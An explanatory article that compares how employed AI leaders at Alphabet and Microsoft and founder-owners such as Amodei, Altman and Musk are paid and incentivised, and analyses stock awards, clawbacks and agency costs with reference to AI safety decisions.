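# How the incentives of employed AI leaders at Alphabet and Microsoft differ from those of founder-owners

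## Who the employed AI leaders and the founder-owners are

A few executives decide how fast their companies build the most advanced AI models, how long they test them and when they release them. Some are *employed leaders*, who run AI development as employees of large listed companies, receive a salary and company stock, and have no founder's stake in the parent company. Others are *founder-owners*, who still lead the companies they founded and hold a large stake in them, special voting rights, or both.

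The distinction matters for AI safety because employed leaders and founder-owners may gain or lose different amounts from the same decision. Most large developers now have a *safety framework*, a set of published rules for testing advanced models and deciding when to hold one back. When a delay would be expensive, the pay, ownership and job security of the person applying those rules could affect the decision.

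The usual examples of employed leaders are Demis Hassabis at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft. Their companies' chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, are also employees and receive most of their pay in stock. The best-known founders in this comparison are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Several of these people changed posts or listed their companies during 2026, so older descriptions of who runs what are often wrong.

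### Alphabet: Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

Hassabis co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He led it, and later the enlarged Google DeepMind, until the summer of 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change of leadership to the laboratory's staff on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory as senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research (work on the most capable models) and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026).

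Hassabis said he was leaving daily operations because artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most intellectual work, was "close at hand" and he wanted to concentrate on its broader development. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring also followed model delays and several prominent departures.

Kavukcuoglu now makes the day-to-day decisions about Gemini. Hassabis was the clearest example of an employed leader until August 2026. Since then he has been a very senior employee with scientific authority but no day-to-day control, and Kavukcuoglu fits the definition more closely.

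Both men work under Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai decides who leads the laboratory and how its work fits the rest of the business. The Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, so a decision to release or withhold a Gemini model is also a decision about one of Google's largest products. The head of the laboratory is therefore unlikely to make it alone.

### Microsoft: Nadella and Suleyman

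Suleyman, another of DeepMind's co-founders, later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024. Although his title is chief executive of Microsoft AI, that is a division of Microsoft, and he reports to Nadella. In March 2026 Nadella narrowed his job. Nadella and Suleyman told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou would lead Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and report to Nadella, with only a secondary "dotted line" to Suleyman. Suleyman kept responsibility for the models and for what Microsoft calls its superintelligence effort, the attempt to build systems that exceed human ability.

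In his message, Nadella said he would judge the models by evaluation scores, lower costs of serving customers, the needs of business clients, and research breakthroughs. He added that human control should stay at the center of the work. By August, there was another layer of management, with Ali Farhadi leading the Superintelligence team. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Farhadi about building Microsoft's own frontier models and about a long-term mission of self-sufficiency.

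Suleyman has some say over how hard Microsoft races. At a conference on 7 December 2026, he said the company was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the absolute frontier because being at the very front costs so much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reported this remark and another, that safety, alignment and containment are the only thing that matters. The lag does not appear to be a safety policy, however, since the reason he gave was cost and he had promised staff "truly SOTA models" (state-of-the-art ones) in March.

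Because Microsoft sells other products, it can also trail in AI more safely than a company that sells nothing else. In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) told investors that its AI strategy depends in part on models and technology from outside partners, many of which also compete with it. Decisions about those partnerships, like the largest spending decisions, are made largely outside Suleyman's division. Arshad (2026) reported in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* that the company spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year. Microsoft warned in its annual report that it is investing in AI before the revenue has fully developed. Nadella, who is both chairman and chief executive, is accountable for those investments.

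Microsoft had six executive officers as of 29 July 2026, according to its annual report, and Suleyman was not among them. This affects what outsiders can know about his pay, because US rules require a listed company to disclose individual pay for only a few people, its *named executive officers*, whom it picks from that wider group.

### The founders, and which of their companies are listed

Amodei co-founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021 and is its chief executive. Altman co-founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2015 and leads it. Musk started xAI in 2023, and his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, has since absorbed it. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller private company, in 2025. According to press accounts that year, she had a weighted vote on its board.

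The contrast between the groups is no longer one of listed companies against private ones, because SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June, and Anthropic passed that in November with $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its offering for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

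OpenAI also took steps toward going public, but has paused. It filed confidentially for a listing earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's documents before the public sees them. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him calling it an "ill-advised moment" and pointing to the work that safety and alignment would require. Altman said the window had moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The safety rationale is Altman's own account, and companies postpone listings for many reasons.

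Listing is only one of the ways in which the groups overlap.

| Person or company | Usual label | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Suleyman | Employed leaders | Both are founders who became employees; Hassabis gave up daily management in August 2026 |
| Alphabet | Employer of employed leaders | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes, though neither is chief executive |
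| Altman | Founder-owner | He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI |
| Musk | Founder-owner | His AI business is part of SpaceX, which has had public shareholders since June 2026 |
| Amodei | Founder-owner | Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private company | It has filed to list, with 2027 as the likely window |

Altman is the hardest to classify. He is a founder without shares, so he lacks the financial tie that makes founder-owners worth comparing with employees, and in that respect he resembles an employee more than Musk or Amodei do. Employees also become founders. In the August reshuffle, two veteran Google engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, set out to start a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit) for machine learning and scientific discovery, with Google's support.

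### The agency problem

The standard account of why ownership should matter comes from *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. It begins with a manager who owns the whole company and so bears the full cost of spending its money on a grander office. If the manager then sells most of the shares, the office is just as pleasant, but the other shareholders bear most of the cost.

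Suppose a manager owns a fraction α of the company, and a decision would bring the manager a private benefit *b* while lowering the company's value by *c*. The manager gains whenever *b* is greater than α × *c*, but the manager and shareholders as a group gain only if *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* falls between α × *c* and *c*, a self-interested manager would make the decision even though it destroys value. For example, a manager with a 1% stake would gain from a decision that brings a private benefit worth $1 million as long as it costs the company less than $100 million.

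This is the *agency problem*, in which the person who decides acts for other people and does not bear all the losses from a bad decision. Jensen and Meckling defined its cost as the sum of what owners spend monitoring the manager, what the manager spends reassuring them, and the value still lost. They worried less about lavish offices than about a manager with a shrinking stake putting less effort into finding profitable new ventures. For the head of an AI laboratory, the private benefit of a decision could be scientific prestige, the excitement of being first, or keeping the job.

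Stock pay is meant to fix the problem by raising α. The most common form is the *restricted stock unit*, a promise of one share that the company delivers if the employee stays until a set date. Promised shares *vest* when they become the employee's property. Alphabet calls its restricted stock units GSUs. A *performance stock unit* is a promise of shares whose number depends on results over a set period. A company might promise a target of 1,000 shares and deliver anything from none to 2,000. Companies often measure those results by *total shareholder return*, the change in the share price plus dividends over the period. *Relative* total shareholder return ranks that return against those of other companies.

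Economists use the term *wealth-performance sensitivity* for how much a leader's wealth changes when the company's value changes by a given amount. Someone who owns 1% of a company gains $10 million when its value rises by $1 billion. The form of the holding also matters, because an employee who leaves before promised shares vest normally forfeits them, whereas a founder who leaves normally keeps shares already owned outright. Stock that vests soon can also encourage *short-termism*, which means giving up long-run value to improve results that investors see soon.

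### What stock pay leaves out

Even a perfect repair of the leader's incentives would align the leader only with shareholders. Advanced AI can also cause *external harm*, which falls on people outside the company and so is not fully reflected in its share price. For example, someone could use a company's model to launch a cyberattack on a hospital. The company would bear some of the harm through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but people outside it would bear the rest.

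Suppose that releasing a model early adds $10 billion to a company's value and does $30 billion of damage to outsiders, of which the company eventually has to pay $3 billion. Shareholders are $7 billion better off, and the world is $20 billion worse off. An employed leader with 0.01% of the shares gains $700,000, while a founder with 10% gains $700 million. The founder's larger stake makes the reward for releasing a thousand times bigger, but it adds no financial reason to consider the $27 billion of damage that the company doesn't pay for.

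The result reverses if the law makes the company pay $12 billion. Shareholders then lose $2 billion, the employee loses $200,000 and the founder loses $200 million. A large stake thus amplifies whatever the share price reflects, giving the founder a strong reason to avoid harms the company must pay for and a strong reason to go ahead when others will pay. We therefore can't tell from the size of their holdings whether founder-owners should be more careful than employees.

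Shareholders can also protect themselves in a way that outsiders cannot. In Jensen and Meckling's account, investors foresee that a manager with a small stake will put their own interests first, and they pay less for the shares, so the founder who sells bears the expected cost. The hospital's patients buy nothing from the founder, so they cannot offset the risk by paying less. Some shareholders share the outsiders' interest, since an investor who owns shares across the whole market loses when one company damages the others. But stock pay ties the leader to the share price of a single company. Conscience and reputation may still restrain a leader, independently of the pay package.

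Money is also only half of ownership. *Cash-flow rights* are the share of a company's value that a person owns, and *control rights* are the share of its votes or board seats that the person commands. The two come apart when a company issues *super-voting shares*, a class with several votes each, which lets holders control the company with a small stake. Take a company with 100 shares:

- The founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each: 10% of the value and 100 votes.
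- The public owns 90 shares with one vote each: 90% of the value and 90 votes.

The founder holds about 53% of the votes but bears ten cents of each dollar the company loses. The other shareholders bear the remaining ninety cents and cannot vote the founder out, which makes the agency problem Jensen and Meckling described harder to solve.

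## How Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella are paid

Neither Pichai nor Nadella founded the company he runs, so each has built up his stake mainly through pay. Both are named executive officers, and their companies publish their pay terms each year in a *proxy statement*, the document a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. Pichai's pay depends mostly on how Alphabet's shares perform against those of other large companies and on the value of two subsidiaries. Nadella's depends on meeting business goals as well as on share returns.

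### Pichai's 2026 award

Alphabet grants its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stock once every three years. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms of the latest award, which a committee of independent directors approved on 4 March 2026. Pichai's salary stays at $2 million, where it has been since 2020. He cannot earn an annual bonus, and the rest of his pay is equity.

The award includes two tranches of performance stock units, each worth $63 million at target. Alphabet will deliver between 0% and 200% of the target number of shares, depending on how its total shareholder return ranks against those of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. One tranche covers 2026 and 2027, and the other covers 2026 to 2028.

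Pichai also received $84 million in GSUs, which require only that he keep his job. A twelfth of them vested on 25 March 2026, three weeks after the committee's decision. The rest vest in roughly monthly instalments until January 2029, each worth about $2.3 million at the price Alphabet used for the grant.

The remaining units are a new part of his pay. Those in Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, have a target value of about $130 million, and those in Wing, its drone-delivery company, have a target value of about $45 million. Pichai earns the target number of units if the value per unit rises over three years by an amount the committee has set. He can earn up to twice that number for a larger rise, and he gets nothing if the value does not rise.

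| Part | If he stays but misses every goal | At target | Maximum | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First performance tranche | $0 | $63 million | $126 million | Relative return, 2026–2027 |
| Second performance tranche | $0 | $63 million | $126 million | Relative return, 2026–2028 |
| GSUs | $84 million | $84 million | $84 million | Staying employed |
| Waymo units | $0 | $130 million | $260 million | Rise in value per unit |
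| Wing units | $0 | $45 million | $90 million | Rise in value per unit |
| Salary over three years | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million | Staying employed |
| Total | $90 million | $391 million | $692 million | |

The $692 million figure is the value of the maximum number of units Pichai can earn, priced around the time of the grant. He could receive more than that if Alphabet's share price rises, and would receive less if it falls. If the share price doubled and both performance tranches paid out in full, those two tranches alone would be worth $504 million instead of $252 million.

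The Alphabet stock in the award has the same target value as in Pichai's previous award, from December 2022, which was 60% performance units and 40% GSUs. All the added value is in Waymo and Wing units, so the share of his equity that depends on performance has risen to 78% at target.

Those units also give Pichai a personal interest in how Alphabet divides its money and attention. Units in Waymo and Wing make up 45% of the award at target, although Alphabet's main business is far larger than either. The committee wants him to concentrate on "developing and scaling" such ventures. It also said the board would continue to actively oversee important matters at both subsidiaries, which is sensible because he supervises them and stands to gain directly from their value.

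If Alphabet dismisses Pichai for cause, he forfeits everything that has not vested. If it dismisses him without cause, or he leaves for what the agreement calls good reason, he can still receive a proportionate number of performance units, based on the final results.

### How a rank becomes a number of shares

The rule for the performance tranches turns on Alphabet's *percentile rank*, which is roughly the percentage of companies in the index that it beats. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the payout changes course at the 25th, 55th and 75th percentiles, with straight lines in between. Alphabet's other top executives start at half their target number of units when the company reaches the lowest qualifying rank. If Pichai's award starts at the same level, the rule is:

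- Below the 25th percentile, he receives nothing.
- From the 25th to the 55th, the payout rises from 50% to 100% of target.
- From the 55th to the 75th, it rises from 100% to 200%.
- Above the 75th, it stays at 200%.

A finish at the 40th percentile would pay 75% of target, or $47.25 million per tranche at the grant price. A finish at the 65th percentile would pay 150%, or $94.5 million. Each extra percentile is worth about $1 million per tranche in the lower band and about $3.2 million in the upper one. Above the 75th percentile, a better rank adds no shares.

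This test is slightly harder than the one Alphabet set in 2025 for its other top executives, who receive their full target if the company finishes at the median. Pichai would receive about 92% of his target for the same result. But if every rank were equally likely, his average payout would be 102.5% of target, so a chief executive with no influence on the company's rank could expect to receive about the target number of shares.

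The performance units can be worth more than the same number of ordinary shares. When Alphabet granted some to Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, in March 2025, it simulated future share prices for itself and its peers and estimated that each target unit was worth about $206. One share cost about $175 at the time. One reason for the difference is that the units tend to pay double when the shares themselves have risen. A target of $63 million is therefore used to set the number of units, and their expected value may be much higher.

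### What the last tranche paid

Pichai's most recent completed tranche came from the 2022 award and covered 2023 to 2025. Alphabet's total shareholder return over those three years was 203.65%, which placed it at the 92.86th percentile of the S&P 100. This was far above the 75th percentile, so Pichai earned 200% of his target.

The committee certified the result on 5 February 2026, and Pichai received 1,348,607 shares, including extra shares in place of dividends. They were worth about $402 million at $297.98, the average price of Alphabet's Class C stock in March 2026. The tranche had a target value of $63 million when Alphabet granted it. The payout was worth more than the target because the number of shares doubled and the rise in the share price, with dividends, multiplied the value by about 3.2.

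Very little of this appears in the annual pay figure that companies must report. Alphabet reported total compensation of $10.9 million for Pichai in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security and $2 million in salary. US rules count stock at its estimated value in the year a company grants it, and Pichai received no grant in 2025. The yearly totals therefore make it look as if he earned about a third as much as Alphabet's chief financial officer, whose reported total was $31.3 million.

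It is hard to tell how much of the return was due to Pichai. Ranking Alphabet against other companies removes the effect of a general rise in the market, but not the effect of a boom in one industry. The ranking includes banks, drug makers and retailers as well as other technology companies, so investors' enthusiasm for AI can raise Alphabet's position without any decision by Pichai.

### Nadella's business goals and stock

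Microsoft pays Nadella by fiscal year, which runs from July to June. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), more than 95% of his target pay is performance-based. His salary makes up most of the rest, so unlike Pichai, he does not receive a large block of stock just for staying.

Nadella's stock comes as performance stock units, which Microsoft calls performance stock awards. The number of shares depends first on business measures that the board's compensation committee reviews each year to reflect developments that drive long-term growth. Microsoft then increases the award if its total shareholder return is well above that of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and reduces it if the return is below the index. For example, if business results earned an executive 120% of the target number of shares and a weak shareholder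 return relative to the index cut that by a tenth, the payout would be 108% of the target.

Revenue and profit affect Alphabet's performance units only to the extent that investors take them into account in the share price. Microsoft pays directly for reaching business goals, and the share price then raises or lowers the amount. If the committee chooses a goal that depends on sales of AI services, those sales affect Nadella's stock award even in a year when investors are unimpressed.

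Growth and profitability goals set in advance determine 70% of Nadella's cash bonus, and the board's assessment of his operational performance in three categories determines the other 30%. For other top executives, the split is half and half. Microsoft argues that using several measures spreads the risk associated with any one of them.

Nadella's pay for fiscal 2025 totaled $96.5 million, up about 22% from $79 million the year before. It included about $84 million in stock, a $9.5 million cash bonus and $2.5 million in salary (Windows Central, 2025). The final value of the stock would depend on later results. Microsoft scored the financial part of the bonus at 117% of target and the operational part at 151.67%. With those parts weighted 70 to 30, the overall score was 127.4%, which implies a target bonus of about $7.5 million, or three times his salary.

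Nadella's total pay for fiscal 2026 fell about 6%, to $90.6 million. A 5% drop in revenue from Xbox content reduced his cash bonus, according to *Microsoft nominates Stripe's Collison to its board and trims Nadella's pay* (Constantin, 2026). *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* (Multiplayer.it, 2026) reported that Microsoft's other businesses met or exceeded their targets. The company asked shareholders to approve the package in an advisory vote at the annual meeting on 8 December.

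Xbox probably explains only part of the reduction. Nadella's total pay fell by $5.9 million, and his cash bonus the year before was $9.5 million, so the bonus would have had to shrink by more than 60% to account for the whole change. That is unlikely in a year when only one business missed its targets, so the reported value of his stock probably fell as well.

The Xbox result also shows how specific the goals in a chief executive's pay can be. Microsoft reported that sales from Azure, its cloud computing business and the one most closely connected with AI, grew 41% in the same year, but weak sales of games and related services still reduced Nadella's bonus. A board that can adjust pay for Xbox revenue could also adjust it for how well the company tests its AI models, if its directors can agree on what good testing is.

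### Cybersecurity as the nearest precedent

Alphabet's executive pay plan has no AI-safety measure. The board says it oversees responsible AI development, and in October 2025 it created a committee for regulatory and operational risks. But work on AI safety changes the payout of Pichai's performance units only if investors react to it.

In February 2025, Alphabet also ended an annual cash bonus that could have included a safety measure. The bonus had a target of $2 million for each of the senior vice presidents among its top executives. Alphabet moved that money into performance stock units, which pay according to relative shareholder return. The directors review each executive's individual performance, so they can still consider safety when they set the size of the next grant. On the current three-year cycle, however, Pichai's next grant would not come until 2029.

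Microsoft's summary of executive pay lists growth, profitability, operational performance and shareholder return as goals, but no separate goal for AI safety. Directors have more discretion over the operational part of the bonus, and they have used it to address a related problem, the security of Microsoft's own products.

Security first counted toward executive pay at Microsoft in fiscal 2025, after a series of breaches. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior US officials, and in April 2024 a US government review panel called the company's security culture inadequate. That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus from July 2024. In assessing Nadella, the board considered his work on the Secure Future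 Initiative, Microsoft's program for repairing its defenses.

According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2024), Nadella asked for a lower cash bonus for fiscal 2024 to reflect his personal accountability for security, and the board reduced it to $5.2 million, about half of what the normal calculation would have produced. His total pay that year was still $79 million because most of it was stock, which the reduction didn't affect.

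The permanent measure involves even less money. If security determines a third of the 30% of Nadella's bonus that depends on operational performance, it accounts for a tenth of his target bonus of about $7.5 million, or $750,000. That is less than 1% of his reported pay for fiscal 2025. An incentive this small is unlikely to outweigh his stock if the two conflict, but it may still be useful because the directors must review and score security every year.

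It is unclear how strict that review is. The operational score of 151.67% came in the first year that security counted. Microsoft may have made good progress on security, strong results in other categories may have raised the total, or the directors may have been lenient. Because the score depends on judgment, an outsider cannot tell which of these explains it.

Security is also an easier case than AI safety in some respects. Microsoft's customers suffer from its breaches and can move their business elsewhere, whereas many of the people at risk from a dangerous AI model are not its developer's customers. Engineers can count unpatched systems or measure how long an intrusion lasted, but there is less agreement on which tests would show that a model is safe. A crude target, such as the number of tests completed, could reward a leader for running many easy ones. These difficulties are a good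 argument for letting directors assess AI safety by judgment, as Microsoft's do with security, but a weaker one for leaving it out of pay decisions altogether.

### Which risks the safeguards reach

Both companies argue that their pay plans discourage recklessness. Microsoft says its plan does not encourage "unnecessary and excessive risk taking" and points to multi-year performance periods, vesting and a mixture of goals. Alphabet says its executives lose money if a gamble damages the company, because they receive most of their pay in stock and must wait for it to vest. It adds that minimum holdings and a ban on hedging keep them exposed to later losses. Alphabet's management reviews all the company's pay programs every year, and the compensation committee concluded in January 2025 that that year's programs did not create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the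 company."

These protections guard against an executive inflating one year's results, collecting a bonus and leaving before the problems appear. A collapse in Alphabet's share price before the end of 2027 or 2028 would reduce Pichai's payout from the two performance tranches. The GSUs are less restrictive than their three-year vesting period suggests, because he receives a new instalment about once a month. No part of the 2026 award depends on results after its performance periods end, so harm that took five years to emerge would affect him only through the shares he had kept.

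Alphabet requires its chief executive to own at least $35 million of its stock, and gives a new one five years to reach that amount. The rule is meant to ensure that Pichai keeps some of his shares. Alphabet's founders have the same minimum, while senior vice presidents, who now include Kavukcuoglu, must own at least $7.5 million. The $35 million minimum is low for Pichai. The shares he received from the 2023–2025 tranche alone were worth more than eleven times as much, so he could sell over 90% of them and still comply.

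A *hedge* is a transaction that pays out when a share price falls. An executive who hedged could keep their shares, and appear to have a stake in the company, while passing the risk to someone else. Alphabet bans all its employees and directors from hedging, from short sales (bets that the price will fall), and from using company shares as collateral for a loan. Executives can still legally reduce their exposure by selling shares after they vest, and only the minimum holding requirement limits how many they can sell.

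A *clawback* lets a company recover pay it has already delivered. Alphabet adopted its clawback policy in October 2023 to comply with US securities rules and Nasdaq listing standards, which also apply to Microsoft. These rules require a company to recover excess incentive pay when it corrects a material error in its accounts. They would not require a clawback if a company negligently released a model too early and criminals used it to attack a hospital, as long as the company's accounts were accurate. A company can choose to adopt a broader policy.

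Pichai's payout formula can even encourage risk-taking. If Alphabet were on course for the 55th percentile, a tranche would pay 100% of target. He might then consider a strategy that was equally likely to raise or lower the company's rank by 20 percentile points. Success would put Alphabet at the 75th percentile and pay 200%, while failure would put it at the 35th and pay about 67%. The average payout would be 133%, so at the grant price the strategy would add about $21 million to the expected value of a $63 million tranche, even though it would not improve Alphabet's expected rank.

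The incentive reverses when Alphabet starts from a higher rank. At the 75th percentile the tranche already pays the maximum of 200%. The same gamble would pay Pichai 200% if it succeeded and 100% if it failed, for an average of 150%, so he would do better to protect the lead. Alphabet finished the last period well above the 75th percentile, which suggests that in a similar period the curve would make him more cautious about its rank. The Waymo and Wing units complicate this because they pay more for large increases in value and their payout cannot fall below zero.

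None of these safeguards covers external harm that Alphabet does not pay for, since even the compensation committee's test concerns damage to the company. Ranking Alphabet against other companies also leaves out harm that they all share. If an AI disaster reduced the returns of every company in the S&P 100 equally, Alphabet's rank would not change, and Pichai would receive the same number of shares, though they would be worth less.

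## How pay reaches Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman

Alphabet and Microsoft disclose their chief executives' pay in detail, but neither publishes what it pays the people who run its AI work. The evidence on Hassabis's and Suleyman's pay consists of a few company filings and some press reports about the deals that brought them in.

### Why neither man's pay is public

Most of what US securities rules require a company to disclose about individuals concerns its *executive officers*. These are its president, the vice presidents in charge of its principal business units, divisions or functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Each company decides which of its staff meet this definition.

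The five executive officers Alphabet listed as of 6 April 2026 were Pichai, Ashkenazi, the chief investment officer Ruth Porat, the chief business officer Philipp Schindler and the chief legal officer Kent Walker. Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind and building its models, was not among them, so Alphabet does not disclose his pay. It does disclose the pay of Walker, who oversees the teams responsible for "responsible AI development".

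The six people named in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) include the heads of finance, marketing and human resources. Judson Althoff, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, is also on the list, so a division head with that title can qualify. Microsoft evidently does not think Suleyman's job meets the definition.

A company's named executive officers are normally its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other best-paid executive officers. Alphabet has five executive officers, so all of them are named. Someone outside this group can earn more than any of them without appearing in the pay tables, and shareholders' advisory vote on executive pay does not cover that person.

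Directors, officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's shares must also report their trades in its stock, usually within two business days. Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* for Pichai, for example, lists him as a director and an officer and shows that he traded under a prearranged plan. Hassabis and Suleyman are not in any of these categories on the latest lists, so they can sell company stock without disclosing it publicly.

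Alphabet (2026) announced in a current report that its compensation committee had approved new stock awards for Ashkenazi, Porat and other executive officers on 7 April 2026, but it would not have had to file such a report for a grant to Hassabis.

The clawback that US rules require applies only to executive officers. Stock exchange rules require independent directors to oversee executive officers' pay, but not the pay of employees below them, such as Hassabis and Suleyman. Pichai therefore probably has the main say over Hassabis's pay, and Nadella over Suleyman's. But Alphabet's ban on hedging does cover Hassabis.

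Alphabet's list predates the August reshuffle. If the board has since made Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu an executive officer, he must now report his share dealings, and the 2027 proxy statement may show his pay.

### Hassabis: DeepMind, Alphabet and Isomorphic

Hassabis gave up his founder's stake when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The reported price was £400 million, according to *Academic, innovator & entrepreneur*, a profile by his former school, Queen Elizabeth's School in Barnet, London. At that price, a tenth of the shares would have been worth £40 million, but how the founders and investors divided the money is unknown, as is whether Hassabis took cash, Google stock or both.

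The sale of DeepMind ended the direct link between its value and Hassabis's wealth. In 2024, the laboratory's main UK company paid £1,011.9 million for staff and related costs, about two and a half times the reported purchase price. A founder who had kept his shares would own part of whatever that spending created. Hassabis benefits through any Alphabet stock he holds, but how much he holds is unknown.

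DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 does not disclose Hassabis's pay. UK companies generally have to state what their directors earn, but Hassabis ran the laboratory without being a director of the legal entity. Its only directors were two other Alphabet executives, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. The company also had no employees. Other Alphabet companies employed the workforce and charged DeepMind for it, and the accounts report that charge as a single total, with no separate figure for stock.

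The accounts show that the Alphabet group wholly owned DeepMind's UK company at the end of 2024, so Hassabis had no direct stake in it.

Hassabis may have a stake in Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded within Alphabet in 2021 and still leads. It grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Isomorphic had 71 employees in 2023 and lost £60 million that year, according to Sifted (2024). The drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis had agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront, and up to $2.9 billion more if it reached certain milestones.

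In May 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital that included Alphabet. This was the company's second round of outside capital, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), and the new investors included sovereign wealth funds.

Outside investment puts a price on the company's shares, which matters for pay because start-ups often give their chief executives shares or options. Whether Isomorphic has given Hassabis any is unknown. In November 2025 Companies House, the UK's register of companies, listed Yi and Bohan as directors of Isomorphic too, so the company's accounts were also unlikely to reveal his pay.

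If Hassabis does hold a stake in Isomorphic, a successful drug might add more to his wealth than a better version of Gemini. In an August announcement with Pichai, he told staff that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic, but he said this was because improving human health should be AI's most important use.

### Suleyman and the Inflection deal

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff of their start-up, Inflection AI, but did not buy the company. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, according to The Information, and investors had valued it at $4 billion. Robison (2024) pointed out in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* that an acquisition would have faced a regulatory challenge. She also noted a potential conflict of interest, because Inflection's third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's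 board.

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure and another $33 million for a waiver of claims over the hiring, for a total of $653 million. Both companies confirmed the $620 million figure to Fast Company for its article *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*.

Accounts differ on what Inflection's shareholders received. An internal document guaranteed them $1.50 for every dollar of equity, at an expected cost of $380 million. But a source with knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that investors in the first funding round were promised $1.50 per dollar and those in the second $1.10.

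The source's version fits the arithmetic better. At $1.50 per dollar invested, $380 million would repay about $253 million. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and a little over $200 million in all its other funding, so the $380 million looks like the cost of repaying the first round alone. Repaying the $1.3 billion at $1.10 per dollar would take another $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, so most of it would have had to come from elsewhere, such as Inflection's unspent money.

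Neither ratio measures what Suleyman gained, because both are returns per dollar invested and founders usually pay almost nothing for their shares.

According to a Microsoft source, the company set Suleyman's pay by considering the market rate for someone of his pedigree, the equity he owned in Inflection, his future performance and his division's performance. He would receive a salary, performance bonuses and Microsoft stock that vests over ten years. The value of the package is unknown. Another source put the cost of the whole Inflection deal at more than $1 billion including pay, which leaves at least $347 million for everyone who moved to Microsoft, including Suleyman.

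If these reports are right, Microsoft partly replaced the stake Suleyman held as a founder of Inflection with stock he holds as a Microsoft employee. The value of his Inflection shares depended on how well Inflection did, while the value of his Microsoft stock also depends on Windows, Office and Xbox.

Suleyman's stock vests over ten years, compared with three for Pichai's award. If it vests evenly, a little over a quarter had vested by December 2026, and he would normally forfeit the rest if he resigned. This gives him a reason to care about Microsoft's share price in the 2030s, which should discourage short-termism, but also a reason not to resign over a disagreement about safety. It is unknown whether he would keep the unvested stock if Microsoft dismissed him. If he would not, opposing Nadella could lose him a lot of money.

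Pay that depends on his division's results could be a stronger incentive for Suleyman than the stock, but its size and the measures used to set it are also unknown. Microsoft may have changed those measures after Nadella moved Copilot out of Suleyman's control in March 2026.

In the table below, disclosed figures come from filings or company confirmation, and reported figures come from the press or other third parties.

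| Person | Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Price Google paid for DeepMind | £400 million | Reported |
| Hassabis | His share of that price | – | Unknown |
| Hassabis | Direct stake in DeepMind's main UK company | None at the end of 2024 | Disclosed |
| Hassabis | Salary, bonus and Alphabet stock | – | Unknown |
| Hassabis | Stake in Isomorphic Labs | – | Unknown |
| Suleyman | Microsoft's license fee to Inflection | $620 million | Disclosed |
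| Suleyman | Microsoft's payment for the waiver | $33 million | Reported |
| Suleyman | Return promised to Inflection's investors | $1.50 or $1.10 per dollar | Reported |
| Suleyman | His own proceeds from Inflection | – | Unknown |
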